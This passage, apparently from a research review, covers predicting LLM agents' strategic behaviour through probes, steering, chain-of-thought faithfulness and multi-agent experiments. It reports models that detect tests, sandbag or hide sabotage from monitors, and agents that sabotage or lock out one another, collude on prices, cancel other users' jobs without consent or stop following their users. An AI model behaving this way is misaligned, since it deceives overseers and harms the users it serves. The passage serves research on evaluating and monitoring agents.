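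Across all 250 games, Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded the twenty highest-scoring tokens at each position and searched them for seven groups of words. Words such as "punish" and "retaliate" appeared in 74 per cent of reasoning segments against the coin-tossing player and 70 per cent against tit-for-tat, but in 56 per cent against always defect. In 71 per cent of rounds, words from this group appeared in the lens but never in the text. For words such as "sucker" and "vulnerable", the share was 97 per cent.

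Every token of a long text has twenty candidates, so a word has many chances to appear, and differences in its count between opponents are more informative than the totals. The words are also ambiguous. "Exploit" was most common against the coin-tosser and the constant cooperator, so it may reflect an opportunity to exploit the opponent as much as a fear of being exploited.

The lens builds on an average causal effect, but a word in its output doesn't prove that the idea behind it influenced the choice in that round. Testing this would require removing the idea from the activations and seeing whether the model still defects. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it. They also tested only one mid-sized model, and only against opponents that don't adapt. Their results provide some evidence about which features of the history the model uses, but little about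 what it treats as a payoff, because the payoffs never changed.

### Changing cooperation from the inside

Researchers often look for a feature by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read it from the model's activations. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) trained a probe that could tell from any layer of Llama-3-8B, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether the opponent in the prompt's history had always defected or always cooperated. This success shows little, because the two kinds of history are trivially easy to tell apart.

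Activation steering is a stronger test, because the experimenter changes the activations and watches the behaviour. The usual recipe is to record the average activations when a model gives, say, altruistic answers, subtract the average for selfish answers, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model plays:

new activations = old activations + β × (altruistic average − selfish average)

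Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5-7B toward generosity or selfishness. In the Dictator Game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering strength of β = 3. Negative values made it slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but below that its gifts grew again. A forecaster who assumed a single scale from selfish to generous would have wrongly predicted that they would keep shrinking.

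A vector derived from one game can change a model's choices in another. In the Trust Game, a player entrusts money to a partner who may keep it. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a vector from the Dictator Game raised the average investment in the Trust Game from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the player's funds, and reversing the vector lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The vector barely changed the answers to three control questions, so it doesn't simply make the model produce larger numbers.

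Lekeas and Stamatopoulos worked on the prisoner's dilemma itself. They took one direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B, a vector v of length 1, and set the component along it to a chosen value c at a single layer and a single token:

new activations = old activations + (c − old activations · v) × v

As c went from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. This is good evidence that the direction causally affects cooperation for that model and those prompts, but much weaker evidence that it captures the model's general attitude to cooperation. Repeating the procedure for finding the direction on new prompts gave a direction almost at right angles to the original each time, and setting the new direction's value to 30 raised the probability of cooperating to no more than 0.51.

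The effect also depends on what the actions are called. In games against their own copies, three larger models always cooperated when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and they had to answer at once. With the labels "Circle" and "Square" and the same kind of payoffs, they cooperated in 52, 36 and 47 per cent of rounds. Llama-3-8B's cooperation instead rose from 2 to 72 per cent with the neutral labels, though the wording of the task had also changed. The internal evidence helps to identify the labels as a feature that Llama-3-8B responds to, because a late surge towards cooperation appeared inside the model in every version with the original labels and disappeared with the neutral ones. A record of the payoffs alone would have left out the labels these models were reacting to.

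The same study shows how an internal measurement can mispredict play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured each model's probability of cooperating after the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. It was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.82 for Llama-3-70B. Yet Llama-3-70B defected almost every time when it reasoned first, scoring 0.00 on a scale where 0 means that both players always defect and 2 that both always cooperate. This conflicts with the study's claim that the order of the probabilities matches how the models played after reasoning. When the researchers described the game as a neutral task but kept its action labels, Llama-3-8B's cooperation rate at temperature zero rose from 2 to 100 per cent, while the internal pattern stayed the same.

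Even a correct account of what a model believes may not be enough to predict what it does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes and steering on three families of open models in games with hidden information. As a game went on, the decoded beliefs drifted away from those Bayes' rule would give, and the models did not reliably turn their beliefs into the best action. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) examined the opposite inference, from behaviour to internal computation, in a repeated hide-and-seek game. None of its measures of behaviour could by itself identify the procedure a model uses internally.

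Most of these steering experiments measured a single decision. In a repeated game, changing one action also changes what the other player sees, which can affect every later move. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* therefore argues that experimenters should replay the rest of the game after each intervention. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results without steering suggest how much the other player's responses could matter. Their larger models always cooperated with each other when they answered at once, but ended up in mutual defection when paired with Llama-3-8B.

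### Written reasoning as evidence

Few observers can read a commercial model's activations, but some can read its chain of thought. If an agent writes "they defected twice, so I'll defect until they apologise", it seems to have stated its policy. Observers can trust such a statement to the extent that the chain of thought is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it includes what actually influenced the choice.

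In the standard experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

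Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged information from a stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5 per cent. This is a concern for repeated games, where agents always see their own past choices and may not acknowledge being influenced by them.

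These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Young's main figures, which use Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, are 69.7 per cent overall and 68.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. Judging by a combination of keyword search and three other models gave 82.6 and 98.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

Which text the observer sees also matters. By a rougher keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Someone who reads only the messages an agent sends to its trading partner would miss most of this information.

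Sun and Zhang found a similar gap between words and actions in games. When they steered their model towards forgiveness, it talked more about rebuilding trust after a betrayal and a judge model rated it as more forgiving, but it sent its partner less money.

A forecaster can use reasoning that isn't fully faithful, as long as it correlates well enough with the action. Young attributes a similar argument about safety monitoring to Baker and colleagues. This correlation is easy to test by predicting the action from the reasoning and counting the errors, but it may change with the next model. OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has better control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI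 told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also says that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, in which a model can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several outside safety experts feared that other companies would take this further, until models reason in a form that people can't read at all.

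### Running copies instead

An observer might object that they don't need to examine an agent's internal computation to know what it will do, because they can run a copy of it and see.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses what happens when one player can pay to simulate another. In its example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money at home. Suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in advance and learn what it will do.

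In the equilibrium with cooperation, Bobble makes its AI defect with a probability of 7 per cent. Alice then gains 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000 = $16,250 on average if she trusts it blindly, and 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000 = $16,250 if she simulates it first, so she is willing to do either. She simulates five times in six, so defecting earns Bobble 150,000 ÷ 6 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Alice doesn't need to know how the AI works, but the model assumes that the simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do and that the AI can't tell when it is being simulated, or at least can't react to it.

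An observer who can run copies of both agents in a closed interaction may come close to these conditions. The copies read the same kind of text the real agents will read, and nothing in it can reveal that the interaction is a trial run. The observer then has little need for probes and lenses, except to save computing time.

The case for running copies is weaker when the observer doesn't have the other agent, or when third parties will add text to what the agents read. The observer then has to test the agent on a sample of possible histories and hope that the real histories are similar.

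### Models that recognise a test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such a sample can establish. In its example, a company puts a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it finds no sabotage, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the company considers the assistant as likely to be malicious as not. If a malicious assistant had a fixed 1 per cent chance of sabotaging each task, its probability of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be very reassuring.

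This calculation assumes a fixed probability of sabotage, which is a much stronger assumption than assuming a fixed policy. For example, "comply if this looks like a test, otherwise sabotage" is a fixed policy, and a model following it passes every test it detects.

Suppose first that the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, gains only from sabotage, and chooses its probability of sabotage, p, to maximise its expected gain, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten real tasks on average, so testing limits the damage but doesn't make the company safe.

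Now suppose that 5 per cent of real tasks contain a clue that could never appear in a test. The assistant's best policy is to comply unless it sees such a clue. It then passes every test and sabotages about 500 real tasks, even if it is tested a million times. This assumes the assistant pursues its goal competently, which may not be true of any particular model. But a system can behave differently in tests without planning to, as when a car's software switches to low emissions during an official test.

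Language models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts as one or the other. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, which came from three companies, each company's newest scored highest. According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

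The score measures an ability, not how often models consider this unprompted or whether they act differently as a result. It also depends on details of the material. For example, every judge, whichever company had made it, found transcripts written by Claude models more like real use. The finding should still worry anyone who measures policies with bare matrix games, because a prompt that lists payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 looks much more like an experiment than like a real task, such as ordering surgical gloves.

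Internal evidence could help here in a way that more test runs can't. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found signs of test recognition in models' activations, and others that changed models' safety-related behaviour by steering or removing those signs. An observer could use the same method on a game by comparing how an agent plays with and without them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues caution that an advanced model might learn to make its internals less informative, though they think this may be harder than behaving well in a standard test.

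Probes can also help an observer decide which histories to run. For the 14-billion-parameter model, histories full of mutual defection are an obvious choice, because there it tends to misidentify tit-for-tat as a player that always defects. Running the model a few hundred times from such histories would show in what share of runs it ever cooperates again.

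## Predictions tested with many agents and open-ended tasks

Most of the games described so far have two players and two actions. Deployed agents may work in groups of dozens, use computers freely, and start without knowing who else is involved. A forecast from a small game helps predict how such agents will interact only if these differences don't change the result too much.

### Objections to small games

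Researchers can easily tell whether a player cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, but the game leaves out most of what a deployed agent can do. Failures in richer scenarios are harder to interpret, because the agents may have been unwilling to cooperate or bad at planning. Models are also sensitive to wording and can recognise tests, so the results may not carry over to real use, especially since models have very probably read about the prisoner's dilemma in training.

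Cooperation can also be a sign of incompetence. A model might share a resource evenly only because it hasn't noticed that it could take more. Researchers would record this as cooperation, but a more capable successor might take as much as it can.

Researchers could instead measure properties of single agents, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment that has become disadvantageous or how well it predicts other agents' reactions, and separately study how each property affects groups. For example, Piatti and colleagues found in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) that agents use a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

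Testing agents individually can fail to predict how they will perform as a group. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and individual agents held the facts that should have decided the choice. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it used. Groups based on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, and groups based on other Claude models in 17 to 36 per cent. Testing the agents alone would have revealed almost none of this difference. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also reports large gaps between individual performance and coordination.

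A group can also do more than its members could alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out an attack, agents used exploits that others had posted on a message board. An observer who forecasts a group's behavior from measurements of single agents therefore still needs to check the forecast with experiments on groups.

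### What a small game can establish

Small games take little compute to repeat. Researchers can change one sentence, run everything again and compare the result with an exact calculation. In contrast, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of agents that share resources such as a calendar or a budget, and running 74 of its scenarios once with teams based on Claude Opus 5 takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

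Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, did this with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini. In each of 60 daily rounds, every agent chose one of two identical roads. If n agents take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes. With 25 agents on each road, every trip takes 60 minutes. This is an equilibrium because an agent that switched roads would need 61.6 minutes. The table gives the median travel time over ten runs for each daily message.

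| Daily message | Travel time | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all agents change roads every morning |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Smaller swings |
| Which road was emptier yesterday | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes | About 96 per cent of agents stay on one road |

The equilibrium forecast of 60 minutes is nearly right for the third message but badly wrong for the fourth. When 47 agents use one road and 3 the other, any of the 47 could cut its trip from 95.2 to 26.4 minutes if it alone switched roads. Few ever did, because the warning that agents would switch discouraged them from switching, and the jam was still there after 100 rounds.

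This result supports the complaint that wording can matter more than payoffs. But it also shows why small games are useful, because in a real city nobody could have isolated the effect of one sentence or known exactly how much time each driver was giving up.

### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also studied a less restricted conflict. Three copies of a Claude model worked on the same program, and each had instructions to translate it into a different programming language. The copies didn't initially know about each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and watched the agents for four hours.

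Before the experiment, an analyst might have modeled this as a game in which each agent either insists on its own language or yields. The payoffs below assume that any finished translation has some value to every user, and that nobody gets a working program if two agents keep overwriting each other's code.

| How many insist | Payoff for insisting | Payoff for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
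| One | 3 | 1 |
| Two or three | 0 | 0 |

The game has three equilibria in which exactly one agent insists. All three insisting is also an equilibrium, because an agent that yields alone doesn't end the fight between the other two. Three copies of one model have no obvious way to choose who should insist, so the analyst might look for an equilibrium in which they all have the same probability of insisting. If each insists with 60 per cent probability, none can gain by changing, and at least two insist about 65 per cent of the time.

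In the experiment, conflict was more consistent than that. Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. The analyst's game leaves out this belief because its players know that the others simply have different instructions. It also leaves out the actions that decided many episodes. Some agents shut the others out of the machine or disguised their own work. Others apologised, repaired the damage and asked for a human to step in.

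How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The analyst's game gives the same forecast for every model because the payoffs don't depend on the model. Agents based on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful.

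Even a truce may not give every user what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the programming languages, and the losers stopped following their users' instructions. One agent, which was working in Rust, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. An analyst could add "propose a contest" to the list of actions, but would probably think of it only after seeing it happen.

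An observer who has seen the 120 episodes can forecast the next one fairly well. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate of truces with Mythos 5 is between roughly 94 and 99 per cent. The observer needs to have seen the agents run in this setting, because the payoffs and the results for Opus 4.6 would not have led to the same forecast.

### Matching prices without messages

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and had to maximise its own profit. The textbook model is Bertrand competition, in which buyers choose the cheapest seller. In a single round, any price well above 10 gives a rival a reason to undercut it, so the analyst would forecast prices close to 10.

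If the game repeats, higher prices can also be an equilibrium. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of G per round. A seller that undercuts the others gets almost G once and nothing afterwards, because the others respond with a price war. If the game stops after each round with probability w, each seller expects to earn a total of G/(nw) by keeping the high price, which is at least G when w is at most 1/n. Eight sellers can therefore keep prices high without exchanging messages if the game lasts at least eight rounds on average.

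When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board that listed their prices to match each other to the cent.

The one-round model misses this because it treats a price only as a way to attract buyers. On a public board, a seller can also use its price to show rivals what it is willing to charge. The model also assumes that sellers expect to be undercut, whereas these agents seem to have expected the others to hold their prices. The repeated game allows for both, but it has equilibria at many prices, so it doesn't determine which one the agents will choose.

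The relevant evidence of collusion is how far the price is above 10, not whether the prices match. Perfect competitors would also charge the same price, and copies of one model might arrive at the same number independently. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but doesn't report the prices or the number of runs for the version without messages.

### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* compares a team of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that serves all the users. It covers 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models from three companies, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. The users' requests compete for something scarce, but compromises are possible. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of the environments. The agents in each team could message each other.

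| Environment and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share time for checks before a software release (same measure) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic (patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

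In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a joint food order or booking. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

Teams wasted tokens from the computing budget on jobs that never finished, but many agents in large teams did nothing. When the team grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst would probably have modelled the budget as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone takes too much because each user bears only part of the harm from overuse. That model fits the waste but not the idleness, because a player in it has no reason to stay idle while its own user's important jobs wait.

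Some agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. Those based on GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, those based on Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and those based on Opus 5 never did. Agents usually achieved more for the group in runs with such interference. For these counts, a Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

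The personal assistants often acted without a relevant message in their context, even though it had been sent to them. Game models miss this problem because they normally assume that a player has read any message it was sent before acting. In 94 to 99 per cent of the runs with a completed order or booking, the agent that completed it had been sent the special request, but the request was in that agent's context at the decisive moment in only 47 to 67 per cent of these runs. When the request was missing, the final order was much less likely to respect it.

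To test this explanation, Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which teams had failed. Opus 5 teams met the request in 73 per cent of reruns when the software blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, and in 45.5 per cent when the software was unchanged. Because almost half of the unchanged reruns succeeded, an observer couldn't have reliably forecast the outcome of a single episode from the scenario and the model.

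Communication had mixed effects. Without messages, the teams that shared a computing budget achieved only 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, where all agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams achieved 81.0 per cent without messages and 69.5 per cent in comparable runs with messages.

The advantage of a single agent also depends on the instructions. In the clinic, three added rules required team members to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. With these rules, the teams' success rates rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, higher than the single agent's rate without them.

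### Why copies of one model are hard to average

In a large group of independent agents, surprising choices by individuals mostly cancel out, but copies of one model may all make the same surprising choice. When 30 agents in one of Anthropic's experiments started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests in a single run, of which the system accepted 117.

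The effect on a forecast follows from a short calculation. Suppose n agents each make a choice with variance σ², and any two choices have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows what this means for 100 agents.

| Correlation r | Variance compared with independent agents | Number of independent agents with the same variance |
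|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2 times | 50 |
| 0.1 | 11 times | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 times | 2 |
| 1 | 100 times | 1 |

If each of 100 agents requests a resource half of the time, the share that requests it typically differs from 50 per cent by 5 percentage points when the agents are independent, and by 36 points when their requests have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more correlated agents barely reduces this difference, because the variance of the share never falls below rσ², where r is the correlation and σ² is the variance of a single agent's requests.

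Mori and Johnson (2026) use the same calculation in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* to explain why language models overload a shared resource. In 43 runs, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 31.25 per cent.

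This is a weak test of the models' ability to coordinate, because their instructions didn't reward coordination. An agent won a point for requesting when there was room and for staying away when there was an overload. In the equilibrium where all four agents request with the same probability, each requests about 65 per cent of the time, and overloads occur in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models came close to this equilibrium. Mori and Johnson also caution that the runs with larger and smaller models may have differed in other ways, such as the personalities in the prompts.

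Correlation may not have caused most of the overloads either. In groups of three agents with one unit available, agents with optimistic personalities overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds, although the measured correlations between their choices were low. Each agent requested the unit about 90 per cent of the time, and three independent agents requesting at that rate would cause an overload in 97 per cent of rounds. The agents therefore requested it too often on average, and an observer could have corrected for this after measuring one of them.

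The average can also be wrong in the other direction. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report that groups of AI agents left capacity unused even though the agents had all seen evidence that it had grown (*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*).

How strongly agents' choices are correlated also depends on what the observer knows. In the two-road game with the warning, about 96 per cent of agents chose the road that had been busier the day before. To someone who doesn't know which road that was, each agent's choice looks like a coin toss, and the choices of any two agents have a correlation of about 0.85. Someone who does know can forecast the split almost exactly. Copies that are hard to forecast can therefore become very easy to forecast once the observer knows what they are all reacting to.

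*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement an observer would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the observer includes. Two independent agents that each request a resource 90 per cent of the time make the same choice in 82 per cent of rounds, so a high rate of agreement isn't by itself evidence of correlation.

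Using different models doesn't necessarily prevent agents from overloading a scarce resource. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models are much better than people at choosing the same action as each other and much worse at choosing different ones, which suggests that more variety would help when a resource is scarce. But *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that greater model diversity increased overloads under scarcity.

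### What repeated and what varied

Some researchers run agents in simulated worlds for much longer. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes Emergence World, a platform by the company Emergence, where agents interact for weeks or months in more than 40 environments and receive live news and weather. Some agents committed simulated crimes. The project's researchers attribute this to distinct personalities that the agents had time to develop.

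Each world provides only one observation of how such a world turns out, however many weeks it runs. If a world descends into crime in its only run, the true probability of that could still be as low as 5 per cent. Researchers also can't repeat a run under the same conditions unless they record the live news and replay it. The crimes show that such outcomes are possible, but estimating how often a model causes them requires many worlds per model.

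The number of runs differs widely between the other experiments.

| Experiment | Runs | What repeated | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads, GPT-5.4 mini | 10 per message | The warning made traffic much worse in all ten comparisons | The size of the effect with other models |
| Conflict over a codebase | 120 per model | Sabotage at the start | How the conflict ended |
| One agent or a team | Usually 20 per scenario and arrangement | The single agent's advantage on average in every environment | The size of the gap and the effect of messages |
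| Requests for a scarce resource | 43 in total | No group clearly did better than random requests | Overloads in 25 to 89 per cent of rounds, depending on the personality in the prompt |

In the two-road game, one model's regular result did not predict other models' results well. Ezaki and colleagues found that the warning added about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 30 for GPT-5.4 mini. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, the warning still made traffic worse, but the agents no longer got stuck on one road. Agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default setting got stuck in all ten runs, including the five without the warning.

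A change in the agents' environment can also end a pattern that seemed stable. In five runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times after 30 rounds. In the next round, between 86 and 98 per cent of agents switched roads, which moved the jam to the other road, and travel times then fell. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), where prices and capacities react to the agents' choices, the agents at first agreed as strongly as theory predicts, but whether they continued to agree depended on the market's institutions.

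People took advantage of the agents' regular behaviour. Ezaki and colleagues tested eight groups, each with 15 GPT agents and 5 people, on the same two roads with the warning in place. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, and the people took it 91 per cent of the time. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips 80. The people did this without an accurate idea of how many players were agents. Across all the mixed groups, participants guessed that 63 to 69 per cent of the players were AI agents, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent.
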